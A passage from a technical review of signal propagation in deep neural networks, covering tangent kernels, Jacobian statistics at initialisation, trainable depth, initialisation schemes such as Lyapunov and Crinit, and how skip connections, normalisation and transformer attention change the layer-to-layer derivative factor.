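The output kernel at layer ℓ is about ρ/(Aℓ), where ρ is the correlation between the two inputs' pre-activations at large depth, and A is 1 for sine and 2 for tanh. The layers above multiply it by about ℓ/L. The two factors of ℓ cancel, leaving ρ/(AL) from every layer, and L layers give

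Θ(x, x′) → ρ/A

The kernel is proportional to the correlation of the outputs, which is the main result of Combette and colleagues.

The cancellation is exact in the sine network with σw² = 1 and q = 1 at the first layer. Adding a layer gives Θ′ = q′ + χΘ, where q′ = (1 − e^(−2q))/2 and χ = (1 + e^(−2q))/2. Θ(x, x) starts at 1 because q does, and it stays at 1 because q′ + χ = 1. In the three-layer table given earlier, the four weight matrices contribute 0.315, 0.240, 0.225 and 0.220 to Θ(x, x). After 100 sine layers, the mean squared tangential derivative has fallen to 0.015, but Θ(x, x) is still exactly 1, and the largest contribution from a layer is only about 1.5 times the smallest.

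A Jacobian that decays like 1/L need not prevent training. Early layers receive weaker errors than late ones but stronger signals, so all layers contribute about equally to training, and the largest stable step size does not depend on depth. If the Jacobian decayed exponentially, no single step size would suit both the early and late layers.

The settings compare as follows for m inputs of equal length:

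| Setting | Θ(x, x) | Θ(x, x′) | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered phase, with biases | Tends to q*/(1 − χ) | Tends to the same value | Grows like χ^(−L)/L |
| Smooth critical line, with biases | Lq* | Lq*/3 | (m + 2)/2 |
| ReLU at (2, 0) | Lq | Lq/4 | (m + 3)/3 |
| Endpoint, sine or tanh | 1/A | ρ/A | That of the correlation matrix |
| Chaotic phase | Grows like χᴸ | Bounded | Tends to 1 |

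A deep network can therefore train both on the line and at its endpoint. On the line, all pairs of different inputs end up with the same kernel value, but at the endpoint the value stays larger for pairs that started out similar. If the inputs are small, ρ is close to their original correlation, and the network first learns the directions along which the dataset varies most.

Combette and colleagues use this to reinterpret spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. They feed a one-dimensional input through random sine waves whose frequencies centre on μ. Their calculation predicts that the network learns frequencies near μ first, so low frequencies come first only if μ is zero. In this setting, the bias comes from how the data is represented rather than from the network that processes it.

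A network that leaves correlations unchanged is nearly linear, and its kernel is close to that of linear regression on the normalised inputs. Combette and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback that such a network cannot build structure that the input lacks, and they leave the trade-off to future work.

Simulations support the formula for orthogonal weights. In networks with 128 layers of 256 neurons, the kernel entries for 32 inputs fell along the predicted lines, with slope 1 for sine and ½ for tanh. In a network with n outputs and L layers of N neurons, the kernel for a pair of inputs is an n × n matrix. With Gaussian weights, finite-width noise builds up with depth, and the matrix's eigenvalues spread like √(nL/N). With orthogonal weights they spread like √(n/(NL)), which shrinks as depth increases.

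### Input derivatives during training

The kernel also determines how the input derivatives change as the network learns. With very small steps, f(x) changes at a rate of −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)rᵢ, where rᵢ is the error at training input xᵢ. Differentiating with respect to an input coordinate gives the rate of change of the slope:

rate of change of ∂f(x)/∂xₐ = −Σᵢ ∂Θ(x, xᵢ)/∂xₐ · rᵢ

Θ(x, x₁) does not change to first order when x moves tangentially away from a training input x₁. If x₁ is the only training input, fitting its label therefore leaves all the tangential derivatives at x₁ unchanged. Gradient descent changes them only when there are other labels to fit.

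Some training methods control the derivatives directly. Kim and Yang analyse a loss that adds λ times the squared length of the input gradient to the squared error at each training input. The penalty keeps the function flat around the training data, so a little noise in an input does not change the output much.

Gradient descent now adjusts the weights in response to both output errors and non-zero derivatives, so the analysis needs an extended kernel. For each pair of inputs, this kernel is an (n + 1) × (n + 1) matrix of inner products between the weight gradients of the output and of its n input derivatives. Its entries come from differentiating the NTK once for each input derivative involved, just as the covariances of the derivatives come from differentiating the output kernel. Kim and Yang proved that, as the width grows, the extended kernel becomes the same for every draw of the weights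 and stays constant during training. Their proof assumes that the full m(n + 1) × m(n + 1) matrix for all m training inputs has only positive eigenvalues.

Training then follows a linear differential equation. Let e be the vector that lists, for each training input, the output's error and √λ times each input derivative. If Θ_λ is the extended kernel matrix with every derivative row and column multiplied by √λ, then

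de/dt = −Θ_λ e/m

All the eigenvalues are positive, so e goes to zero. The trained network fits every label and is exactly flat at every training input.

λ therefore has no effect on the final function. The solution is a kernel regression whose targets are the labels and zero derivatives, and the factors of √λ cancel. An infinitely wide network can fit both sets of targets exactly, so there is no trade-off between them. λ does affect how fast the derivatives disappear. In a sine network with one hidden layer and a single training input, with σw² = 1 and the first-layer scaling used above, the kernel entry is 1 for the output and about 1.57 for a tangential derivative. With λ = 0.01, the tangential derivative therefore decays about 64 times more slowly than the output's error would without the penalty. The network fits its labels long before it becomes flat, so if training stops early, the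 derivatives may not have disappeared.

### Kim and Yang's tests at finite width

The extended kernels of untrained GeLU and erf networks with one to three hidden layers moved closer to the predicted limit as Kim and Yang increased the width from 64 to 8,192.

The training experiment used 224 records of forest fires in Algeria, each with 11 input values and a yes-or-no label coded as ±1. The networks had depth 11, the penalty λ was 0.01 and the step size was 1. Over 2,048 steps, Kim and Yang tracked the largest difference between any entry of the network's kernel and that entry's infinite-width value. This difference grew more and more slowly during training, and it was smaller for wider networks at every step they checked.

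These trends agree with the theorem, but the widths were too small to confirm it. Even at 8,192 neurons per layer, the difference was larger than the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting NTK matrix, so the deviations could still alter the slowest parts of training. Kim and Yang put the sufficient width at roughly m²(log m)^(12L), ignoring a step of the proof that gives no rate. For 224 inputs and L = 11, the logarithmic factor alone is about 10⁹⁷. The proof therefore gives no useful guarantee for networks of practical size, and only the measurements support applying the theorem to them.

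The assumption about eigenvalues also failed for shallower networks in Kim and Yang's tests. The smallest eigenvalue of the ordinary NTK was positive at every depth they tested, but that of the extended matrix, which has 2,688 rows for this dataset, became positive only from depth 6 for erf and depth 11 for GeLU. They suggest that a shallower network lacks the flexibility to pass through all the labels while staying flat at each of them.

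They also split the kernel-regression solution into its eigenvector components and measured each component's accuracy on test data before and after small perturbations of the inputs. Accurate components also tended to be robust when training included the penalty, but accuracy and robustness had little or no correlation under standard training.

### The assumption that features barely move

All of this treats the NTK as constant, which is possible because a wide network has so many weights that none has to move far. In the scaling used here, each trainable parameter starts at a size of about 1, so the N² parameters in a hidden layer form a vector of length about N. The NTK is of order 1, so the parameters move a total distance of order 1 to fit the labels, and the relative change in a hidden layer is about 1/N. The first and last layers have only about N parameters each, so their relative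 change is about 1/√N. Lee and colleagues measured both rates in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, after 131,072 steps on 128 images of digits.

They also found that trained networks closely matched their linear approximations in larger experiments, including one with a 1,024-channel convolutional network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The approximation error grew with dataset size and shrank with width. However, they acknowledge that some layers of modern networks may be far from this regime.

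In the lazy regime, the weights barely move, so the hidden activations, or features, that the network computes from an input barely change either. In the rich regime, training changes the features, which also changes the slopes and partial Jacobians, so statistics from initialisation no longer determine the kernel. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, and that their kernel then evolves towards the function they are learning. This can greatly reduce how much data they need if the initial kernel suits the task poorly.

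The scale of a network's output, like its width, helps determine the training regime. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), multiplying the output of a finite network by a large constant makes training lazy, while a small constant promotes feature learning. With a large constant, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the labels.

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, studied ReLU networks whose depth L grows in proportion to their width N. By their formula, for critical networks with as many inputs as hidden neurons, the standard deviation of Θ(x, x) across draws of the weights is about half its mean when L/N is 0.1, and nearly five times its mean when L = N. As depth and width grow together at a fixed step size, the expected relative change of Θ(x, x) after one training step tends to zero for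 ordered networks and grows without bound for chaotic ones. So among these networks, the frozen kernel is most reliable in the ordered phase, where it is also worst at separating inputs.

Even in the ordered phase, the neural tangent kernel is only approximately constant during training. Seleznova and Kutyniok trained ReLU networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons on handwritten digits, at weight variances σw² of 1, 2 and 2.2. The initial kernel does not depend on the labels, but as training proceeded, its values for two images of the same digit rose relative to those for different digits, most rapidly in the early stages. The kernel changed appreciably even at σw² = 1, which is in the ordered phase.

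Researchers disagree about whether features are learned in the lazy regime. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a definition of features under which they evolve at infinite width, although each individual weight converges to its initial value. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a feature, and it doesn't affect the equations for the outputs.

The proofs of a constant kernel also cover only a fixed number of outputs, as Combette and colleagues point out. Researchers don't yet know how the kernel evolves when the number of outputs grows along with the number of hidden neurons, the case Combette and colleagues associate with large language models.

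## Do Jacobian statistics at initialisation predict which networks train?

In plain networks (those without skip connections or normalisation), Jacobian statistics predict training failure better than success. If differences between inputs fade exponentially with depth, training usually stalls. But many networks that avoid this decay also train badly, and some train well but do poorly on new data.

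### Trainable depth follows the depth scale

Schoenholz and colleagues tried to train networks with 10 to 300 layers on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They set σb² to 0.05 and varied σw² between 1 and 4. For each σw² they calculated ξ, the depth scale for the correlation between two inputs. Networks trained if they were no deeper than about 6ξ.

At that depth, the trace of the inputs' original similarity has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. By this rule, an ordered network with χ = 0.9 trains up to about 57 layers, and a 300-layer network needs χ above 0.98. The boundary was the same for both datasets, two optimisers and different lengths of training. The factor of 6 comes from the experiments, and Schoenholz and colleagues could not explain it.

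They also used dropout to test whether the size of the gradients or the correlation between inputs limits trainable depth. Near criticality, dropout leaves the size of the gradients stable but erases information about how similar two inputs were. Dropping 1% of the activations limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ predicted the trainable region at dropout rates of 1%, 2% and 6%. The mean squared size of J would not have predicted this limit.

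Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, repeated the test with convolutional networks of 10 to 600 layers on MNIST. The 6ξ boundary again matched the results closely.

### Isometry and training speed

If χ = 1 in every network, does the spread of the singular values still matter? Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10, using three critical settings and both kinds of weights. The infinite-width formulas for the relative variance of the squared singular values give roughly:

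| Setting | Orthogonal weights | Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, σw² = 1.05 | 1 | 200 |
| tanh, σw² = 2 | 100 | 300 |
| ReLU, σw² = 2 | 200 | 400 |

Orthogonal weights should therefore help a lot in the first setting and much less in the other two, and in the experiment they did. The orthogonal tanh network with σw² = 1.05 learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. Each curve is an average over 30 networks, and Pennington and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every combination of setting and optimiser. The ranking was the same for all four optimisers.

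In orthogonal tanh networks of depth L with q* = 0.025, the best learning rate fell like 1/L, while the number of steps to reach 25% accuracy grew only like √L. At 200 layers, lowering q* allowed larger learning rates, which sped up training. Over a whole run, however, a small but non-zero q* gave faster learning and higher test accuracy than the smallest q*. Near-isometry also lasted longest during training at this small but non-zero value.

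Tanh and ReLU networks differ in more than their singular values. In the infinite-width limit, two inputs with correlation 0.5 have a correlation of about 0.56 after 200 tanh layers with σw² = 1.05, but about 0.999 after 200 ReLU layers. The ReLU network may train slowly because its inputs have become almost indistinguishable.

Comparing orthogonal with Gaussian weights at the same variances is fairer, since both give the same correlations at infinite width. But when the depth is half the width, Gaussian weights also add noise to the size of the signals and gradients, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of this noise from those of the spread of the singular values.

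The same caveat applies to a result from Xiao and colleagues, who trained two 4,000-layer convolutional tanh networks on MNIST with the same critical weight variance. The network with orthogonal weights reached 95% test accuracy after 10,000 steps, while the one with Gaussian weights was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000. They also used a variant of the orthogonal scheme to train networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers, and the number of passes through the data did not increase with depth.

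Isometry is associated with much faster training in very deep plain networks, but it is less clear how much of the speedup comes from the singular values themselves.

### Lyapunov initialisation for very narrow networks

Kogler and colleagues propose Lyapunov initialisation, which enlarges the weights until the Lyapunov exponent λ is zero, to keep the typical signal in a narrow network from vanishing. Multiplying all the weights of a bias-free leaky ReLU network by a constant s adds ln s to λ, so a factor of e^(−λ) makes the exponent zero.

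At width 10 and negative slope α = 0.1, this raises the standard deviation of Gaussian weights from the He value of 0.445 to 0.514. Over 100 layers, He initialisation shrinks a typical signal to about half a millionth of its original size.

A second version of the recipe, sampled Lyapunov initialisation, also counters the random fluctuations that remain at zero drift. It draws a number of candidate networks proportional to √L and keeps the one whose average output norm is closest to 1. The selection happens before training and needs only forward passes.

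Kogler and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST, with 100 layers of width 10 and 100 random seeds per method. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method. All four Lyapunov variants (Gaussian or orthogonal, sampled or not) clearly beat the Glorot, He and standard orthogonal schemes. Networks either failed to train or averaged above 85% accuracy, so the better initialisation mainly raised the chance that a network would train. Sampling helped in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), but the unsampled versions did better later.

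In a second task, networks with 60 layers of width 2 learned the polynomial x⁵ + x² − x between −1.5 and 1.5. A network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of about 3.19. The table gives the median training loss among the best 80 of 100 seeds:

| Initialisation | After 2,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Glorot | 3.02 | 3.34 |
| He | 3.17 | 3.18 |
| Standard orthogonal | 3.17 | 0.60 |
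| Lyapunov, Gaussian | 2.38 | 0.63 |
| Lyapunov, orthogonal | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Sampled Lyapunov, Gaussian | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Sampled Lyapunov, orthogonal | 0.47 | 0.10 |

Leaving out the worst 20 seeds favours the unsampled Lyapunov networks, because some of these networks start with enormous outputs. Kogler and colleagues report that the ranking holds for other cut-offs, as long as the cut-off excludes some of these outliers.

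Exponential decay greatly delayed training in the standard orthogonal networks but did not prevent it. Their exponent is −0.533, so 60 layers shrink a typical signal by about fourteen orders of magnitude. The networks had learned almost nothing after 2,000 steps, but by 7,000 steps their median loss was 0.61.

### What adaptive optimisers can repair

Small gradients alone need not be a problem, since a larger learning rate can offset them. Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods* that the difficulty comes from gradients and curvature vanishing together. A network much deeper than it is wide then starts in a nearly flat region, where ordinary gradient descent has little gradient to follow.

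Their simplest example is a chain of L linear neurons, each with one weight. Suppose all the weights start at the same value w₀ < 1 and the chain has to learn to output its input, which is 1. The solution is w = 1. The gradient for each weight contains the product of the other L − 1 weights, so at first w grows at a rate of about wᴸ⁻¹. Under gradient descent with very small steps, reaching the solution takes a time of at least

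(w₀²⁻ᴸ − 1)/(L − 2)

Starting from w₀ = 0.5, this is about 32 for 10 layers and about 6 trillion for 50.

RMSprop, an adaptive optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a tiny gradient that keeps its sign still produces a step of roughly the chosen learning rate. In experiments by Orvieto and colleagues, the number of steps RMSprop needed to train such chains did not depend on depth. They report the same benefit in wider networks and deep convolutional ones.

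The other experiments suggest that initialisation still matters with adaptive optimisers such as RMSprop and Adam. The 6ξ boundary also held for RMSprop, and Pennington and colleagues found the same ranking with both optimisers. Kogler and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for their MNIST runs, and the standard schemes still did much worse.

A likely reason is that rescaling gradients restores their size but does not help the network separate inputs whose activations have become nearly identical. The chain has no inputs to tell apart, so gradient size is its only problem.

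A network can therefore train despite exponential decay, but in practice a plain network many times deeper than its depth scale rarely trains in a reasonable number of steps, even with an adaptive optimiser.

### The Crinit recipe

For tanh networks, the edge of chaos is a line of settings, so criticality alone does not determine q*. Caesar gives a rule for choosing q* and combines it with the finite-width correction in a recipe called Crinit.

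A larger q* makes the network more nonlinear but also makes the similarities of different pairs of inputs more alike. To measure any resulting loss of information, Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs through each of many random tanh networks. Their decorrelation ε ranged from 0.001 to 1, and Caesar measured how much information ε at the output gave about ε at the input. Along the critical line, this information stayed constant until the network had narrowed the thousandfold range of ε by a factor of about e, and then fell.

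Crinit places the network at this limit, where κL ≈ 2 and κ is the coefficient in ε′ ≈ ε − κε². For tanh the recipe is:

1. Choose q* so that κL ≈ 2. This gives 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96.
2. Set σw² to e^(−a/N)/P(q*), its value on the infinite-width edge multiplied by the finite-width correction.
3. Choose σb² so that the signal variance settles at q*. If this would require a negative σb², use the bias-free point on the finite-width edge instead.
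4. Scale the first layer's weights so that the first pre-activations already have variance q*.

ReLU has no free parameters to tune at its critical point, so Crinit replaces it with a leaky ReLU. The negative slope is 0.59 for 32 layers and 0.74 for 96, so the deeper network is closer to linear.

### Where the gain comes from

Caesar trained 100 networks per rule on MNIST, with 64 neurons per layer, for two epochs of stochastic gradient descent with momentum. A pilot run chose one of three learning rates for each rule and depth. The mean test accuracies were:

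| Initialisation | 32 layers | 96 layers | Networks of 96 layers reaching 85% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, PyTorch default variance | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0 |
| tanh, LeCun (σw² = 1) | 0.944 | 0.713 | 10 |
| tanh, He (σw² = 2) | 0.939 | 0.567 | 0 |
| tanh, infinite-width edge | 0.951 | 0.893 | 88 |
| tanh, Crinit | 0.952 | 0.903 | 91 |
| tanh, orthogonal, σw² = 1 | 0.954 | 0.943 | 100 |
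| tanh, orthogonal, infinite-width edge | 0.958 | 0.955 | 100 |
| tanh, orthogonal, Crinit | 0.958 | 0.955 | 100 |
| ReLU, He | 0.910 | 0.491 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, Crinit | 0.940 | 0.925 | 79 |

(In the last row, the accuracy at 96 layers leaves out 21 networks that diverged. At a third of the learning rate none diverged, and the mean was 0.911.)

Networks initialised with PyTorch's default variance, which shrinks the signal threefold per layer, learned nothing. Tanh networks with He initialisation are chaotic, with χ of about 1.1, so at infinite width the variance of the derivatives grows about 25-fold over 32 layers and more than 10,000-fold over 96. The 25-fold growth did little harm.

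The other failures occurred without exponential decay or growth, so avoiding both is not sufficient for good training. The tanh networks with LeCun's rule and the ReLU networks with He initialisation are both critical, yet they fell far behind at 96 layers. The signal weakens with depth in these tanh networks, and ReLU makes all inputs look alike. Leaky ReLU reduces the second problem and recovers most of the lost accuracy.

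The width correction contributes little to Crinit's advantage. At 96 layers, the difference between Crinit and the infinite-width edge was 0.009, with a standard error of 0.012. In a larger comparison at 32 layers, with 1,000 networks per rule, the accuracies were 0.95146 and 0.95140. Crinit reached 85% training accuracy slightly sooner, after an average of 158.5 steps instead of 165.7.

The learning rate mattered more. At the rate chosen in the pilot, three of Crinit's hundred tanh networks ended below 0.65 accuracy. At a third of that rate, mean accuracy rose from 0.903 to 0.918.

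Halving the width to 32 doubles the correction. With that width and 32 layers, Crinit needed 11% fewer steps than the infinite-width edge to reach the same accuracy. At 96 layers neither worked well, with accuracies of 0.660 for Crinit and 0.684 for the infinite-width edge. The bias-free point that Crinit uses at this width has a q* of 0.31, about twice the value given by the rule for 96 layers.

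Orthogonal weights gave a larger and more reliable gain. On the infinite-width edge at 96 layers, they cut the mean number of steps needed to reach 85% training accuracy from 504 to 112. They also made LeCun's variance usable, raising accuracy from 0.713 to 0.943. These networks are 1.5 times as deep as they are wide, so the noise from Gaussian weights is strong and probably accounts for part of the difference.

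### The first layer and the limits of J

Most of Crinit's gain over the standard rules comes from the choice of q* and the smaller first layer. Caesar separated their effects by training 96-layer tanh networks for two epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Networks initialised with LeCun's rule reached 0.576, those with Crinit and a standard first layer reached 0.754, and those with full Crinit reached 0.798.

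The first layer helps because its smaller weights change more in relative terms, an effect unrelated to J. A gradient step on a weight does not depend on the weight's own size. At 96 layers, Crinit's first-layer weights are 2.8 times smaller than usual, so their relative steps are 2.8 times larger.

Caesar also kept the weights at their usual size and scaled down the input instead. This gives the same random function at initialisation, and therefore the same distribution of J, but relative steps 2.8 times smaller than usual. After four epochs, validation accuracy was 0.825, compared with 0.846 for the smaller weights. No statistic of the input-output Jacobian can predict this difference, which appears only in the derivatives with respect to the weights.

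Tuning also narrows Crinit's lead. When Caesar searched for the best σw² in bias-free tanh networks, two-epoch accuracy at 96 layers rose to 0.766. The best values were 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of the calculated finite-width edge at 1.31. Adding Crinit's first layer to the tuned networks gave 0.800, the same as Crinit within the error, so a search can also find the setting that Crinit calculates.

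The search used a coarse grid, so it supports the theory only loosely. In a separate scan at width 32, accuracy rose until σw² was about 1 + 2/N and then stayed flat up to 1.5. Training requires the signal to survive, but it does not require one exact value of σw².

These 2026 tests are all small, with widths from 2 to 64, and they cover only two simple image datasets and two toy problems, one of them the polynomial. Many of the networks are deeper than they are wide, which is when finite-width effects are strongest. At a width of 4,096, the shift of 7.9/N in σw² would be only about 0.002. Caesar's tests also leave out the normalisation and skip connections that ReLU networks normally rely on.

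### Trainable networks that generalise poorly

A network that fits its training data can still perform poorly on test data. The networks of Schoenholz and colleagues reached 100% training accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but their test accuracy was 98% on MNIST and only 55% on CIFAR-10. The gap between training and test accuracy was even wider for the deep chaotic networks in the previous section.

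A convolutional network can have an isometric Jacobian and still generalise poorly. Xiao and colleagues first used orthogonal weights spread evenly across the filter positions. On CIFAR-10, their networks with 32 or more layers reached 100% training accuracy, except for one with 8,192 layers, whose training they stopped early. Test accuracy fell steadily with depth, to about 70% at 2,048 layers, and the deepest network did only slightly better than a fully connected one.

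Their explanation is that each layer averages the covariances over neighbouring positions, which blurs the spatial structure of the image. With a kernel spanning three positions on a ring of eight, each layer multiplies even the slowest-fading pattern by about 0.805, so about a thousandth of it remains after 32 layers.

The remedy, called Delta-Orthogonal initialisation, is to put all the initial weight on the central position of each filter, so that the layers do not mix neighbouring positions until training makes the other weights non-zero. A 10,000-layer network initialised this way reached 82% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both schemes preserve the length of every signal that passes through a convolution, so the singular values of J cannot explain why one generalises better.

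The extra depth did not improve accuracy either. Xiao and colleagues found that test accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution reached 89.9%, well above the 10,000-layer network, which had to shrink the images first to save computation. In Caesar's MNIST experiments, every rule under which networks trained at all gave lower accuracy with 96 layers than with 32.

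## How do skip connections, normalisation and attention change the derivatives?

The networks described so far pass every signal through a weight matrix and an activation function at each layer. Most modern networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalisation, which rescales the signal to a fixed size. Both change the layer factor χ. When they are combined in the right order, the derivatives scale as a power of the depth instead of growing or decaying exponentially.

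### Skip connections raise the layer factor

With a skip connection of strength μ, a layer computes

z⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = μz⁽ˡ⁾ + Wφ(z⁽ˡ⁾) + b

The part containing φ is the branch, and μ is usually 1. The layer's Jacobian is μI + WD, where D again holds the slopes. In the mean squared size the cross terms average to zero, because the weights have mean zero, which leaves

χ = μ² + σw² E[φ′(z)²]

With μ = 1, the factor is never below 1, so the derivatives cannot vanish exponentially, but they can easily explode. In a ReLU network with He initialisation, each layer now doubles the mean squared derivative, so 50 layers multiply it by about 10¹⁵. Without biases, the signal variance grows at the same rate as the mean squared derivative, which is also true of a plain ReLU network.

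S-shaped activation functions slow the growth. Doshi and colleagues show that with erf and μ = 1, q grows in proportion to depth, which pushes most neurons onto the flat parts of φ. The growth factor at layer ℓ falls towards 1 as 1 + c/√ℓ, where c = 2σw²/(π√(σw² + σb²)). With σw² = 1 and no biases, it is about 1.07 at layer 100. The mean squared derivative then grows like e^(2c√ℓ), which is faster than any power of the depth but slower than an exponential. They call this regime subcritical.

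Another remedy is to shrink the branches. If each branch in a network of L layers adds c/L to its layer's factor, the product (1 + c/L)ᴸ stays below e^c at any depth. Free probability shows that this also limits the spread of the singular values. When a branch's contribution β is small, the squared singular values of I + WD have a relative variance of about 2β, so L layers with β = c/L add up to about 2c, compared with at least L for a plain Gaussian network. With c = 0.1, the residual network stays close to isometry at any depth, even with Gaussian weights and ReLU, because the skip connection preserves the directions that ReLU deletes.

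### Measuring the factor in a real network

For complicated architectures it is often easier to measure the derivatives than to calculate them. The quantity that Doshi and colleagues use is the averaged partial Jacobian norm (APJN). For layers k and ℓ of width N, it is

APJN(k, ℓ) = E[(1/N) Σᵢⱼ (∂zᵢ⁽ˡ⁾/∂zⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾)²]

where E averages over random weights. This is the mean squared singular value of the partial Jacobian, and in a wide network it equals the product of the factors χ from layer k to layer ℓ. For a network built from identical blocks, measuring it across a single block near the output, where the signal variance has settled, gives the factor per block. Doshi and colleagues located the edge of chaos in plain networks this way.

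Computing the full Jacobian J would take one backward pass per output, but random vectors can estimate the sum of its squared entries without computing the full matrix. If the entries of a random vector u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of uᵢuⱼ is 1 for i = j and 0 otherwise, so the average of ‖Jᵀu‖² equals that sum. In the two-neuron example at the start, the sum is 4.71. With random signs as entries, u is (1, 1) or (1, −1), up to an overall sign. These give ‖Jᵀu‖² = 8 and 1.41, which average to 4.71.

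Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, use random unit vectors at the output and multiply the result by the number of outputs. They penalise large derivatives during training. With one random vector per example, the penalty increased the computation needed to train a small digit classifier by only about 30%. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes the forward version, which draws a random vector u at the input and computes Ju in a forward pass.

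The number of random vectors needed depends on the singular values. For Gaussian u, one estimate has relative variance 2(1 + V)/N, where V is the relative variance of the squared singular values. Across a single ReLU layer with 500 neurons and Gaussian weights, V is 2 and the typical error is 11%. Across 50 such layers, V is 100 and the error is 64%, which averaging over ten vectors reduces to 20%. Measuring across one late block is therefore less noisy and also takes less computation.

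### Layer normalisation and the everywhere-critical network

Layer normalisation takes the vector of pre-activations for one input, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. In a wide network the mean is close to zero, so this amounts to dividing by √q. The Jacobian divides small changes perpendicular to the vector by √q and removes changes along it, because lengthening the vector does not alter the normalised result.

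After normalisation the entries are standard Gaussians at every layer. For a standard Gaussian z, define

A = σw² E[φ′(z)²] and B = σw² E[φ(z)²] + σb²

B is the variance of the next pre-activations, and the layer factor is A/B. Changing the weight variance now has little effect because it scales A and most of B together. For ReLU the factor is σw²/(σw² + 2σb²), which equals 1 for every weight variance without biases. For erf the factor is 1.23 without biases, again for every weight variance, and Doshi and colleagues find that it falls to 1 when σb ≈ 0.324σw.

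Adding a skip connection of strength μ < 1 moves the factor closer to 1:

χ = μ² + (1 − μ²)A/B

For erf without biases, μ = 0.9 reduces it from 1.23 to 1.04, which lengthens the depth scale from about 5 layers to 24.

At μ = 1 the behaviour changes. The normalisation acts only on the input to the branch, and the skip connection carries the unnormalised signal. Each layer therefore adds B to the signal variance, which is about ℓB after ℓ layers, while the branch's contribution to the factor is A divided by that variance:

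χ ≈ 1 + A/(ℓB)

The logarithm of the product is about (A/B)(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/L), or (A/B) ln L, so the APJN grows like L^(A/B). Doshi and colleagues conclude that such a network is critical, meaning free of exponential growth and decay, for any choice of σw² and σb². The derivatives still grow, in proportion to depth for bias-free ReLU, but the signal variance grows just as fast.

They tested this on Fashion-MNIST with networks of 50 layers and 500 neurons per layer. After ten epochs, networks with both components had trained over the whole range of variances, whereas plain networks had not. They also trained MLP-Mixers, image classifiers built from fully connected layers, with 100 blocks on CIFAR-10. The Mixers trained well from various initialisations with μ = 1, but only near the critical line with μ = 0.5.

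### Batch normalisation keeps inputs apart at a price

Batch normalisation also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but it computes them for each neuron across a batch of inputs. Subtracting the mean removes whatever the inputs have in common, so in a large batch the normalised pre-activations at two inputs are uncorrelated. A ReLU layer raises their correlation to 1/π (about 0.32), and the next normalisation removes that correlation. The activations at different inputs therefore keep pointing in many different directions, and the matrix of activations keeps its rank, unlike in a plain critical ReLU network.

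The same subtraction enlarges the derivatives. With weight variance σw², the next pre-activations have variance σw²/2, of which σw²/(2π) is common to all inputs. Batch normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the rest, so the factor is

χ = (σw²/2)/(σw²/2 − σw²/(2π)) = π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.47

Changing the weight variance has no effect on this number. Over 50 layers the mean squared derivative grows about 200-million-fold. (Doshi and colleagues print the square of π/(π − 1), but their recursion gives the value here.)

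Skip connections help here too. With μ = 1, the variance that distinguishes the inputs builds up from layer to layer, and the factor becomes about 1 + 1.47/ℓ. The architectures compare as follows, with μ = 1 wherever there is a skip connection:

| Architecture | Layer factor at layer ℓ | Growth of the mean squared derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connections, ReLU | 1 + σw²/2 | Exponential |
| Skip connections, erf | 1 + c/√ℓ | e^(2c√ℓ) |
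| Layer normalisation, ReLU, no biases | 1 | None |
| Layer normalisation and skip connections | 1 + A/(ℓB) | ℓ^(A/B) |
| Batch normalisation, ReLU | 1.47 | Exponential |
| Batch normalisation and skip connections, ReLU | 1 + 1.47/ℓ | ℓ^1.47 |

### A transformer reduced to two numbers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, process a sequence of n tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, each represented by a vector of d numbers. Each block has an attention layer and a small fully connected network, the MLP, both with skip connections. The attention layer adds a weighted average of linearly transformed token vectors to each token's vector. The weights come from a softmax, which turns a row of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The MLP acts on each token separately.

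The Jacobian now includes the derivative of every token's output with respect to every other token's input. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculates its mean squared size under three assumptions:

1. All tokens have the same squared length, qd, and every pair has the same inner product, pd.
2. The network is wide enough for the entries of the token vectors to be jointly Gaussian.
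3. At initialisation, every attention weight is 1/n.

The first assumption holds on average at every layer if it holds at the input, so q and p are enough to describe the whole sequence. Let r be the variance scale of the attention layer (the product of the variances of its two weight matrices, before division by d) and m half the corresponding product for the MLP. Write q̃ and p̃ for the values of q and p after normalisation, and q̂ for the mean squared slope of the normalisation. For long sequences, the updates are:

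| Layer | q increases by | p increases by | APJN is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | r p̃ | r p̃ | 1 |
| MLP | m q̃ | m q̃ κ(p̃/q̃) | 1 + m q̂ |

Here κ is the ReLU correlation map, and κ(cos θ) = K(θ), where K is the function from the earlier ReLU example. Layer normalisation gives q̃ = 1, p̃ = p/q and q̂ = 1/q.

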